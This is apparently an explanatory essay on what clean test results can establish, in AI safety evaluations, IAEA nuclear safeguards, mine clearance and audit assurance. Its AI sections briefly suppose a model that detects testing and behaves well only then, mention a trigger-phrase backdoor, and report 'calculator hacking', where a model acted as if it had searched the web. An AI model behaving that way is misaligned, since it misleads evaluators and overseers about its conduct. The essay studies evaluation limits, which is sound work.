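Testers often have fewer independent trials than requests. Many suites contain requests that their writers produced from one template by changing a word or two. An assistant that refuses one of these requests will probably refuse the rest, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests would.

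Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of requests per template, and ρ is the correlation between answers to requests from the same template, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the company's 520 requests came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, the effective sample size is 274, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough correction and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from template to template. That model gives a bound of about 0.8 percent in this example. If ρ were 1, the company would effectively have 52 trials and a bound of 5.6 percent.

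The company can't estimate ρ from its clean run, because 520 identical results contain no variation to measure. It would need a run with some harmful answers, such as a test of an assistant it knows to be dangerous.

Test messages are even less independent when testers adapt. According to Kaur, an expert who sends the assistant a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If five experts each do this and all fail, that makes five trials, and the upper bound on the chance that such an attack succeeds is 45 percent. Counting all 500 messages as trials would give 0.6 percent.

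One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed requests. In an example with invented figures, Kaur supposes that a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed requests at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models instead of 10 percent, even five failures in a row cut the odds by less than ninefold. Judging a campaign therefore requires its success rates against both dangerous and acceptable models.

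Testers also have to decide whether to count requests or answers, because the same request can get different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers used ordinary random sampling to collect 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

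Mistakes by the AI judge that marked the answers could explain part of this rise. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63 percent of the requests would get at least one false flag. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged answers to only 17.9 percent of the requests when it marked another model, Olmo-3-7B. Either way, "the assistant refused all 520 requests" means only that it refused each of them once.

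If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, its answers may not be independent at all, because they all depend on the same decision. Kaur argues that more requests then cannot provide more information than that decision does.

### Ruling out a capability, or several

Developers also use clean results to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, treats such claims as a one-sided statistical test. Testers choose a threshold, such as a success rate of 1 percent. They may conclude that the model is below the threshold only if a model at the threshold would rarely have scored so low.

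Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few runs for the thresholds their policy claims implied. This mistake is easy to make when tasks take a long time to run. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate of 26 percent.

They also propose sequential testing, in which testers reassess the evidence as it comes in and stop when they have enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average. But it still needs about as many clean attempts as the rule of three requires. If testers would stop after m clean attempts, a model exactly at the threshold p will reach that point with probability (1 − p)^m. To keep this probability below 5 percent at a threshold of 1 percent, they need at least 299 clean attempts, whatever stopping rule they use. The savings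 must therefore be relative to larger tests, which allow for a few successes.

Testing for more harms makes it more likely that at least one test comes back clean by luck. Suppose an assistant is exactly at the threshold for ten different harms, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of coming back clean. A company that runs all ten tests and announces which harms it has "ruled out" then has about a 40 percent chance of being wrong about at least one.

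Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5 percent by the number of harms. With ten harms and 520 clean requests for each, the bound for each harm rises from 0.57 to about 1.0 percent. The other, Simes's, is less strict when several results are strong. The company needs no correction if it makes its claim only when all ten runs are clean, because a harm whose true rate is at the threshold would cause at least one failure in its own run 95 percent of the time.

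The rule of three can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Adding the company's ten bounds of 0.57 percent gives a total harm rate of 5.7 percent. But if that were the true total, the chance of ten clean runs would be about one in ten trillion. The 95 percent bound on the total is still about 0.57 percent.

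Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made a careful claim of this kind about GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted that any new type of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate below 0.00286 percent. They audited about 700,000 conversations, well above the 100,000 trials that Kaur uses as an example of a feasible limit, and found no new type.

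Their threshold is almost seven times what the rule of three would give for that many conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types, and they assumed that the audit would notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times and would never miss one that did. The evidence for the last assumption is thin. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught "calculator hacking", in which an earlier model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is one fairly common behaviour. Still, readers can see what the claim depends on.

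### Test requests unlike real ones

The upper bound applies to real use only if, as Kaur requires, some assumption links real requests to the test. Suppose the assistant always gives a harmful answer to one type of request. That type makes up 1 in 1,000 requests in the pool the testers draw from, but 1 in 10 requests from users. The assistant has a 59.4 percent chance of passing a test of 520 requests, after which it will give harmful answers to a tenth of its users' requests. A longer test would probably reveal the problem, but not if the pool contains no requests of that type.

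One possible linking assumption is that no type of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so the company's bound becomes 5.7 percent. But to justify the factor of ten, the company needs to know what people will type.

Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had a 0 percent failure rate on the extremism section of Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real requests that drew bad answers from earlier models. In actual use, the measured rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold between the two models, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers. The exact multiple means little, since the lower rate can represent only one or two cases in the data. But the rate also rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6, and both models again had no failures on the test.

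Their alternative is to make the test resemble real use. They take past conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next answer. Among the 13 cases where both methods made a prediction and the real rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly in 12, while Challenging Prompts was correct in 7. Although the assumption linking test and use was more plausible than usual, the method underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulation did not match real operating conditions closely enough. The researchers suspect that such mismatches arose mainly because they generated the answers with a different software pipeline from the one in actual use, a problem they have since corrected.

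*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML 2026 paper, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when such assumptions are enough. They prove that testers can draw conclusions about a whole family of environments from a limited number of tests if the environments overlap enough. The number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. They also prove that testing from the outside cannot, in general, establish claims about every possible input, even for Boolean circuits (simple networks of logic gates) of limited size. A circuit that misbehaves on a single input looks the same from the outside as a harmless one until someone tries that input.

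### Whether smarter sampling escapes the limit

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 percent). They suggest that testers could oversample the conversations most likely to cause failures and then correct for the skew, a method called importance sampling.

Angell and colleagues do this by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

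This method matched ordinary sampling with a twentieth to a tenth as many answers, and it could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. By the rule of three, 500 clean answers from the original model would only rule out rates above 0.6 percent.

The improvement depends on seeing some harmful answers. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if the altered model gives harmful answers at rate q, the chance that n samples contain none is (1 − q)^n. This is the formula behind the rule of three, with q in place of p. A clean run on the altered model therefore shows that q is small, but it shows that p is small only if the alteration brings out every important kind of harm the original model can produce. A harmful behavior that the added vector suppresses could be rarer in the altered model than in the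 original, and Beh and colleagues prove that when q is much smaller than p, importance sampling can fail where ordinary sampling succeeds. So the testers again need a linking assumption, this time between two models instead of two sets of requests.

With a poor alteration, the testers also need many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number required is roughly e^D, where D measures how much the distribution the testers sample from differs from the one they want to learn about. They need about 150 samples if D is 5 and over three million if D is 15. If they sample from the unaltered model and its harm rate is p, e^D is 1/p, so altering the model helps only if the altered model's answers resemble the harmful answers that the original would give.

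Angell and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling only on requests that had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. They did not test its accuracy on requests that had produced none, which is the case that matters most for clean results. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. When they had another model reword each request in 25 ways, the worst rewording of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. The method also requires the weights of the model being tested, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

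*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without the model's weights by splitting the event into more likely steps. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, the method finds the prompts with the longest answers so far, searches near them for prompts with even longer answers, and repeats. If each of three steps has a 10 percent chance, the final event has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

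This works because length comes in degrees, which gives the search a measure of progress. The search would be much less useful against a model that behaves perfectly until a trigger phrase appears. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be taken as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Some researchers have obtained bounds that hold with certainty instead of 95 percent confidence, but these are lower bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's possible answers to one request as a tree that branches at each word. The search follows the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true harm rate for that request cannot be lower than this sum, because any harmful answers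 the search missed would add to it.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling on a small budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2 percent on the rate of harmful answers. On the same budget, the tree search proved that the rate was at least 1 in 2.4 million. An answer counted as harmful only if it contained one of three listed phrases. The lower bound is enough to refute a claim that harm is impossible, but a claim of safety requires an upper bound, which the researchers still get by counting clean answers.

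## How inspection bodies limit a finding to what they could inspect

Larger samples don't help inspectors who cannot reach the place where the harm would be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has faced this problem for decades. Its "safeguards" include inspections, audits of nuclear accounts, cameras, seals and laboratory samples. With these, inspectors can often show that a government's fuel is still where the government said it was, but it is much harder to show that the government has no secret plant elsewhere.

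### How Iraq changed the wording

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It gives the IAEA the right and duty to make sure that safeguards cover all nuclear material, declared or not, in the state's peaceful activities. But before 1991, inspectors mostly verified what states had declared, as Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues explain in *IAEA Safeguards*.

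The IAEA planned its inspections of declared plants around four figures: a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the time within which inspectors should notice its loss, the probability of detecting that loss (the check's sensitivity), and the probability of a false alarm. A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. These figures gave the IAEA a fairly rigorous way to judge a clean result at a declared plant, but they did not apply to plants the state had not declared.

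In its annual statements, the agency generally reported that no material under safeguards had been diverted from peaceful use, or that all of it was accounted for. Some statements added that this assurance was not absolute. It depended on the type of agreement, on the cooperation of the state and its plant operators, and on the agency's staff and equipment.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Hibbs and colleagues note that the discovery raised no doubts about how the agency had checked declared material. Its statements about that material could be true, but readers could learn nothing from them about the secret programme.

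In its statement for 1991, published in June 1992, the agency said it had not detected any event indicating the diversion of a significant quantity of material under safeguards. Its older wording had described what happened to the material rather than what inspectors detected. The agency also admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", especially at sites that states had not declared, and blamed gaps in its information and its own practices.

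Earlier in 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors had confirmed that the agency must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Soon afterward, the agency could not establish that North Korea's first declaration was complete. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it must tell the agency much more, including about their uranium mines and manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material.

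The agency published the first results in 2000, in the report for 1999. It reported finding no indication of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities in two states with the new protocol, and called this the "broader conclusion". After the Iraqi discovery, the agency had taken about nine years to obtain the access it needed to say anything positive about undeclared material.

### Which findings permit which conclusion

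The current rules appear in the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. Before the agency concludes anything about a state, it must have done enough inspection work, evaluated all the relevant information it has, and followed up anything that didn't add up. It then asks whether it has found any indication of three things:

1. Diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful activities.
2. Undeclared production or processing at declared sites, such as an enrichment plant making extra material off the books.
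3. Undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere else in the state.

If the agency finds no indication of the first two, it can conclude that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To conclude that "all nuclear material" did so, it must also find no indication of the third. It can draw this broader conclusion only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force and the agency has completed its evaluation.

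States with other kinds of agreement get narrower conclusions. The table combines the rules with the 2024 counts reported by Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

| Access the state has granted | What the agency found no indication of | What it concluded remained in peaceful activities | States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All three | All nuclear material | 75 |
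| The same, evaluation unfinished | The first two | Declared nuclear material | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | The first two | Declared nuclear material | 31 |
| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Diversion or misuse of those items | Those items | 3 |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | Undeclared withdrawal of safeguarded material | Material in selected facilities, unless properly withdrawn | 5 |
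| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | Not applicable | No conclusion | 15 |

Three more states had joined the NPT without bringing the required agreement into force, so the agency could not draw any conclusions about them. For 2025, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still being evaluated.

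The entry for India, Israel and Pakistan shows how narrow such a conclusion can be. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, but the IAEA can still truthfully report that the items under safeguards there remained in peaceful activities, because the weapons programmes use other material and plants. Shortening this to "Pakistan's nuclear material is in peaceful use" would make it false.

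The 61 states in the second row have granted the access needed for the broader conclusion. The agency has not reported any undeclared activity in these states, but it has not finished looking for it, so it has not yet drawn that conclusion.

For the 31 states with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency looks for signs of undeclared activity and would report any that warranted it. But the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* explains that without the protocol, the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that the state as a whole has no such activity. This caution is sensible, because an agency that relies on satellite images and other outside sources could easily miss a plant inside an ordinary building.

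The last row of the table comes from a recent rule change. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. Under the original 1974 text, a state doesn't have to send the agency a first inventory, and the agency has no right to carry out verification there. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and approved a revised text, but some states kept the old one.

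In its statement for 2023, the agency concluded that declared material remained in peaceful activities in all 45 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. It warned in a footnote that it would stop drawing this conclusion for states with the old text. In 2024 there were again 45 such states, but the agency drew the conclusion for only 31. It drew none for the other 14 because it had no right to check there. Those states had not necessarily done anything suspicious, and many probably had almost no nuclear material.

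### From "no indication" to "all nuclear material"

In its annual statement, the IAEA reports that it found no indication of undeclared material and concludes "on this basis" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In drawing a conclusion about a whole country from the results of a search, the IAEA assumes that the search would probably have found a secret programme if there had been one.

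The agency justifies this assumption partly by the variety of its evidence. Evaluators compare a state's accounts and declarations with inspection results, public sources and information from third parties. A secret enrichment plant would need equipment, uranium and trained people, so a government would have to hide it from several kinds of search. The agency also does a great deal of checking. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals checked in 2025.

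These totals don't measure sensitivity, because inspectors could check every seal in a country and still miss a plant that has none. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a more relevant planning method. For each state, analysts work out the technically possible routes to material for a bomb, including routes through secret plants. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times.

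The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets higher detection goals for the shorter routes a state could take to nuclear weapons material, and for routes that use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It then sets a performance target for detecting each step along a route, and a team assigned to the state chooses inspections and desk research to meet those targets. To detect steps at undeclared sites, the team relies heavily on visits allowed by the Additional Protocol and on analysis at headquarters.

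This amounts to setting a required sensitivity for each way of cheating. Checking whether the IAEA achieves that sensitivity is much harder. Engineers can measure how often an inspector finds known cracks in metal, but nobody can build a set of secret enrichment plants to measure how many the IAEA finds.

Past failures are little help in judging how reliable the broader conclusion is. The agency still considers it very likely that a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was a reactor that Syria should have declared. But neither Syria nor Iraq before 1991 had an Additional Protocol in force, so these cases mainly show what the older methods could miss. Nobody has publicly exposed a secret weapons programme in a state that held the broader conclusion at the time. This is only mildly reassuring, because some of those states, such as Andorra and the Holy See, probably had no programme to expose.

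Critics have focused on how the agency reaches its judgements. When it began planning safeguards around whole states instead of individual plants, Russia and some other governments worried that this gave officials too much discretion and let in unreliable intelligence from other countries. Hibbs and colleagues, writing for a dialogue between Russian and American experts, support the search for undeclared activities but say the new approach has made it harder to make decisions, manage information and evaluate effectiveness. They argue that the agency's credibility depends on clear procedures that lead to impartial and technically sound conclusions.

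The IAEA replies that it follows uniform procedures, has briefed members of its Board on them, and has further standardised its analysis. By mid-2025 it had applied the revised method to 45 states with the broader conclusion, and it describes the results as "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the question about sensitivity, because two teams could follow the same procedure, reach the same conclusion and overlook the same plant. The agency also had to fit the new method within its existing resources, and for almost all states the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

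A mistaken broader conclusion could also weaken later checks. After drawing the conclusion, the agency can inspect declared sites less often and less intensively, as it did in 70 states during all or part of 2023. A government that takes declared fuel usually needs an undeclared plant to turn it into weapons material, so theft of the fuel is less worrying when the agency is confident that no such plant exists. But if the agency were wrong about the plant, it would have relaxed its checks on fuel that the government could turn into weapons material.

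The broader conclusion seems to be a reasonable expert judgement that the agency words too flatly. It has no confidence level, unlike the claims about livestock disease, and "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" sounds like an observation. The statement is still much better than "verified safe" because the agency prints the finding just before the conclusion, so readers can see that the conclusion rests on the finding. News reports often keep only the conclusion. According to the headline on a Gulf News article, Rasheed (2026), *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, the United Arab Emirates has secured the agency's "highest nuclear safeguards assurance". The broader conclusion is the highest one available, but a reader of the headline can't tell that it starts from a search that found nothing.

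### When inspectors lose access

In Iran, the IAEA has had to report a third outcome. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States bombed three. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A September deal to resume inspections collapsed in November.

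By February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once since the attacks, except for a power plant under construction, according to *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, an Associated Press report from that month (Liechtenstein, 2026). They had not entered the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and all inspections stopped. The agency resumed work in early June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

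The IAEA's June 2026 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran and one smaller location. Apart from those at Bushehr, the agency neither entered any of them during the reporting period nor received information about their condition. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The agency says it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

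A year earlier, the agency could have reported the same stockpile with considerable confidence, but such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Under its guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved it. After a year without either, they have lost what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" and would need to find and measure the material again.

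Even careful reporters can omit the date of an estimate. The Associated Press article from February quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the current size of the stockpile, but also states, citing the agency, that Iran "maintains" 440.9 kilograms. That figure is an estimate for one day in June 2025, and the present tense presents it as current in February 2026.

The agency could still use satellite images, which showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw activity at two enrichment sites, but said it could not confirm what the activity was or what it was for without access. In January it told Iran that without reports and inspections it "would not be able to conclude" that no declared material had been diverted.

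This finding neither clears Iran nor accuses it. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, warned that the uranium enriched to 60 percent could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but added that this did not mean Iran had one. Under Bayes' rule, an inspection that never took place has no likelihood ratio, because it produced no result. Whether someone thought diversion likely or unlikely in June 2025, they have learned nothing from the inspectors that would change their mind.

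Iran's refusal of access might be evidence of diversion, since a government with something to hide has more reason to keep inspectors out. But Iran also has reasons that would apply if it were hiding nothing. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported in November that Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attack. Iran also wanted its nuclear information kept confidential. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, but how much weaker is a matter of political judgement, which inspectors cannot measure.

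On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, the agency's Board separately found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The same resolution included a finding about what inspectors could establish, which was that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. Under Iran's agreement, this second finding is enough for the Board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and inspectors do not have to prove that a bomb programme exists.

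Iran drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of proof. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna responded to an agency report of May 2025 with an *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, which argued that "the absence of any evidence of diversion" to military use reaffirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. The argument had some force then for declared material, because inspectors were still doing a lot of work at declared sites. It was much weaker for undeclared material, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and inspectors had lost the access that might have revealed any. The argument now has no force for the material at the bombed sites.

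Some outside experts think the agency now discloses too little. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complained that the June 2026 report gave much less detail on where the enriched uranium might be than Grossi had given in interviews, and no information on several other possible sites. The agency has good reason to keep guesses out of its formal findings, but it could list possible locations under a separate heading without claiming to have verified them. Governments deciding what to do next would find that useful.

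The agency has also limited the third outcome to the places where it applies. According to the EU statement, the agency's report on 2025 drew no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, rather than about the whole country. Ukraine shows that deciding when to withhold a conclusion involves judgement. War prevents the agency from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. For 2025, the agency drew the narrower conclusion but not the broader one, and found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern. The EU credits the work of inspectors in the field but does not explain how much material can go unverified before the agency has to withhold a conclusion.

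The inspection gap in Iran remained in November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), one of the IAEA's main worries is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began, but they have never seen it. The agency said in its June report that it did not know exactly where the plant was.

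### Cleared land and "mine-free" countries

Deminers face a similar problem, since they search some ground thoroughly and must decide what to say about the rest. The International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, divide land no longer under suspicion into three categories by how people checked it.

Land is "cancelled" when surveyors find no evidence of mines after studying records, questioning residents and looking at the area, without searching the ground. It is "reduced" when they reach that conclusion after a technical survey, which sends detectors, dogs or machines into part of the area. It is "cleared" only when deminers have searched it and removed or destroyed all the specified hazards to a specified depth.

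A farmer may be able to use all three kinds of land, but the evidence for each is different. If the only people who knew about a minefield have died or fled, surveyors could wrongly cancel the land. Clearing it would probably reveal the mines, but would cost much more. Deminers can't afford to dig up every field that was once suspected, so the standards call for "all reasonable effort" and for records that keep the categories separate. If a mine turns up later, investigators can see whether anyone had searched the spot with a detector.

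The clearance depth limits the claim further. National authorities set it according to the kinds of mines they expect, the soil and the planned use of the land. For small mines it is often between 10 and 20 centimetres. A field cleared to 13 centimetres may be fit for grazing, but its certificate does not cover foundations dug a metre deep. Floods and drifting sand can also bury mines deeper than they were laid.

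For a whole country, "mine-free" would claim that there are no mines anywhere, at any depth. Under the Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, a member state has the more achievable duty of making every effort to identify the areas where it knows or suspects there are mines, and then destroying all the mines in them. When Mozambique finished this work in 2015, its government declared the country free of known mined areas, which news reports often shortened to "mine-free". Under the treaty's model declaration, a state also promises to report and clear any previously unknown mined area found later, so finding one would not make the original declaration false.

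## How auditors word different levels of assurance

Nuclear inspectors choose their wording mainly according to what they could access, while auditors have rules that tie wording to how thoroughly they checked. After thorough work, an auditor gives an opinion, such as "the figure is fairly stated". After less work, the auditor reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the figure is wrong.

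The rules for assurance on most subjects other than company accounts come from ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Accountants use it to check statements about matters such as carbon emissions or compliance with a law. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015), a national edition of the standard, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor may accept a higher risk but must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither level provides certainty, partly because auditors check samples and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

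Detection risk is the chance that an auditor's procedures miss a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to the people relying on the figure. It equals 1 − sensitivity. Auditors can control this risk, but not how prone the figure is to error or whether the company's own staff would catch a mistake. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2011), the draft of the current standard, explains that the threshold for a material error is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance is therefore not allowed to ignore larger errors than one giving reasonable assurance, but is more likely to miss an error of any given size.

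### One figure, two conclusions

Suppose the company with the AI assistant announces that in 2025 its staff reviewed 96 percent of users' reports of harmful answers within two working days. It hires an auditor to check the figure. The table shows what the auditor might do at each level of assurance. The details are invented, but the differences between the levels follow the standard.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
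|---|---|---|
| Questions to staff | Asks the head of the review team how staff log reports | Asks the same questions and checks the answers against other evidence |
| The company's controls | Does not test them | Tests whether the software stops staff from changing the date on a report |
| Comparisons | Checks that quarterly totals rose and fell roughly as user numbers did | Predicts each month's total precisely enough to expose a material error |
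| Individual reports | Traces 15 from the user's message to the reviewer's decision | Traces 150 |
| Outside evidence | None | Gets server records from the company's hosting provider |
| Conclusion | "Based on the work described here, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 96 percent figure is materially misstated." | "In our opinion, the 96 percent figure is fairly stated, in all material respects." |

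An auditor giving limited assurance must investigate warning signs before issuing a clean report. If reports of harmful answers halved in December while the number of users doubled, the auditor would have to keep investigating until they could conclude either that a material error was unlikely or that there was one. In 2011 the IAASB considered requiring extra work only when an error was likely, rather than whenever one was possible. It rejected the idea because auditors would then sign reports despite having cause for suspicion. The rule doesn't help, though, if the auditor's initial questions are too superficial to reveal any warning signs.

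### When neither conclusion is possible

The company could also hire an accountant to carry out "agreed-upon procedures". The two agree on a check, such as comparing the dates on 40 reports, and the accountant might then write that staff had reviewed 39 of them on time. The accountant draws no conclusion about the 96 percent figure and gives no assurance. Readers have to decide what 39 out of 40 means and whether 40 reports were enough. "Our grader flagged none of 520 answers" is a similar statement.

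An auditor may find that some of the evidence is missing. Suppose a company has lost its review logs for March. If the auditor can reconstruct that month from emails, the loss doesn't affect the conclusion. If not, and the gap could hide a material error, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which covers the company's reported figure "except for" the possible effects of the missing month. If the company has lost most of the year's logs, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to express a conclusion because there was too little evidence to form one.

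Auditors can also qualify a conclusion when they find a material error whose effects are limited. If the error undermines the whole statement, they give an adverse conclusion. In the example, an auditor who established that the true figure was 60 percent would conclude that the company's figure was not fairly stated.

An auditor who has seen nothing suspicious may still have to issue a disclaimer. If the company's logs are gone, nothing has come to the auditor's attention, but the auditor is not allowed to give that as a conclusion because there is too little evidence. An auditor's "nothing has come to our attention" is therefore a stronger statement than "we checked and found nothing", which testers can truthfully write after a worthless test.

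When the client itself withholds evidence, the auditor may need to resign. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text also counts a client's refusal to confirm something in writing as evidence.

### What the report has to name

An assurance report has to identify the criteria, the definitions and rules the auditor used to judge the statement. One company might measure customer satisfaction by how many complaints it resolved, and another by how many customers came back within three months. In the example, "reviewed" could mean that a person read the report or that a program sorted it into a folder. An auditor could properly approve the 96 percent figure under one definition and reject it under the other. The standard also bars vague descriptions such as "in substantial compliance", since readers can't tell which parts of the criteria the company failed to meet.

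The auditor also has to state the scope clearly. A conclusion about how the review team performed in 2025 doesn't cover 2026, when the company might halve the team. The auditor dates the report so readers know how recent the information was.

The report also has to state that the company is responsible for its figure and the auditor for the conclusion about it. The party responsible for the subject cannot be the auditor or the report's only intended reader. Under these rules, the company's own testers could not give assurance about its assistant, however good their test was.

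The auditor also has to summarise the work. This summary is normally more detailed for limited assurance, because readers can't otherwise judge how far to rely on "nothing has come to our attention". An auditor who uses a symbol for the conclusion, such as a badge on a website, also has to make the written report readily available, for example through a link.

### The same sentence after different amounts of work

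For limited assurance, an auditor may do just enough work to make a noticeable difference to readers' confidence, or almost enough for reasonable assurance. The standard has one form of conclusion for the whole range.

Suppose one in five figures of a certain kind contains a material error. One auditor's procedures would find 30 percent of those errors, and another's would find 80 percent. If neither raises false alarms, the probability of an error after a clean report is about 15 percent with the first auditor and about 5 percent with the second. Both could write the same conclusion, provided the first auditor's work counted as meaningful.

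The same procedures can provide different amounts of evidence. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, compares two kinds of limited assurance. When auditors review a listed company's half-year accounts, they mostly question managers and look for unusual figures. This works fairly well because the same auditors have already examined the company's annual accounts and know how its systems work. The same procedures would reveal much less about the company's carbon footprint if the figure came from one employee's spreadsheet, had never been audited and had no established pattern to compare it with.

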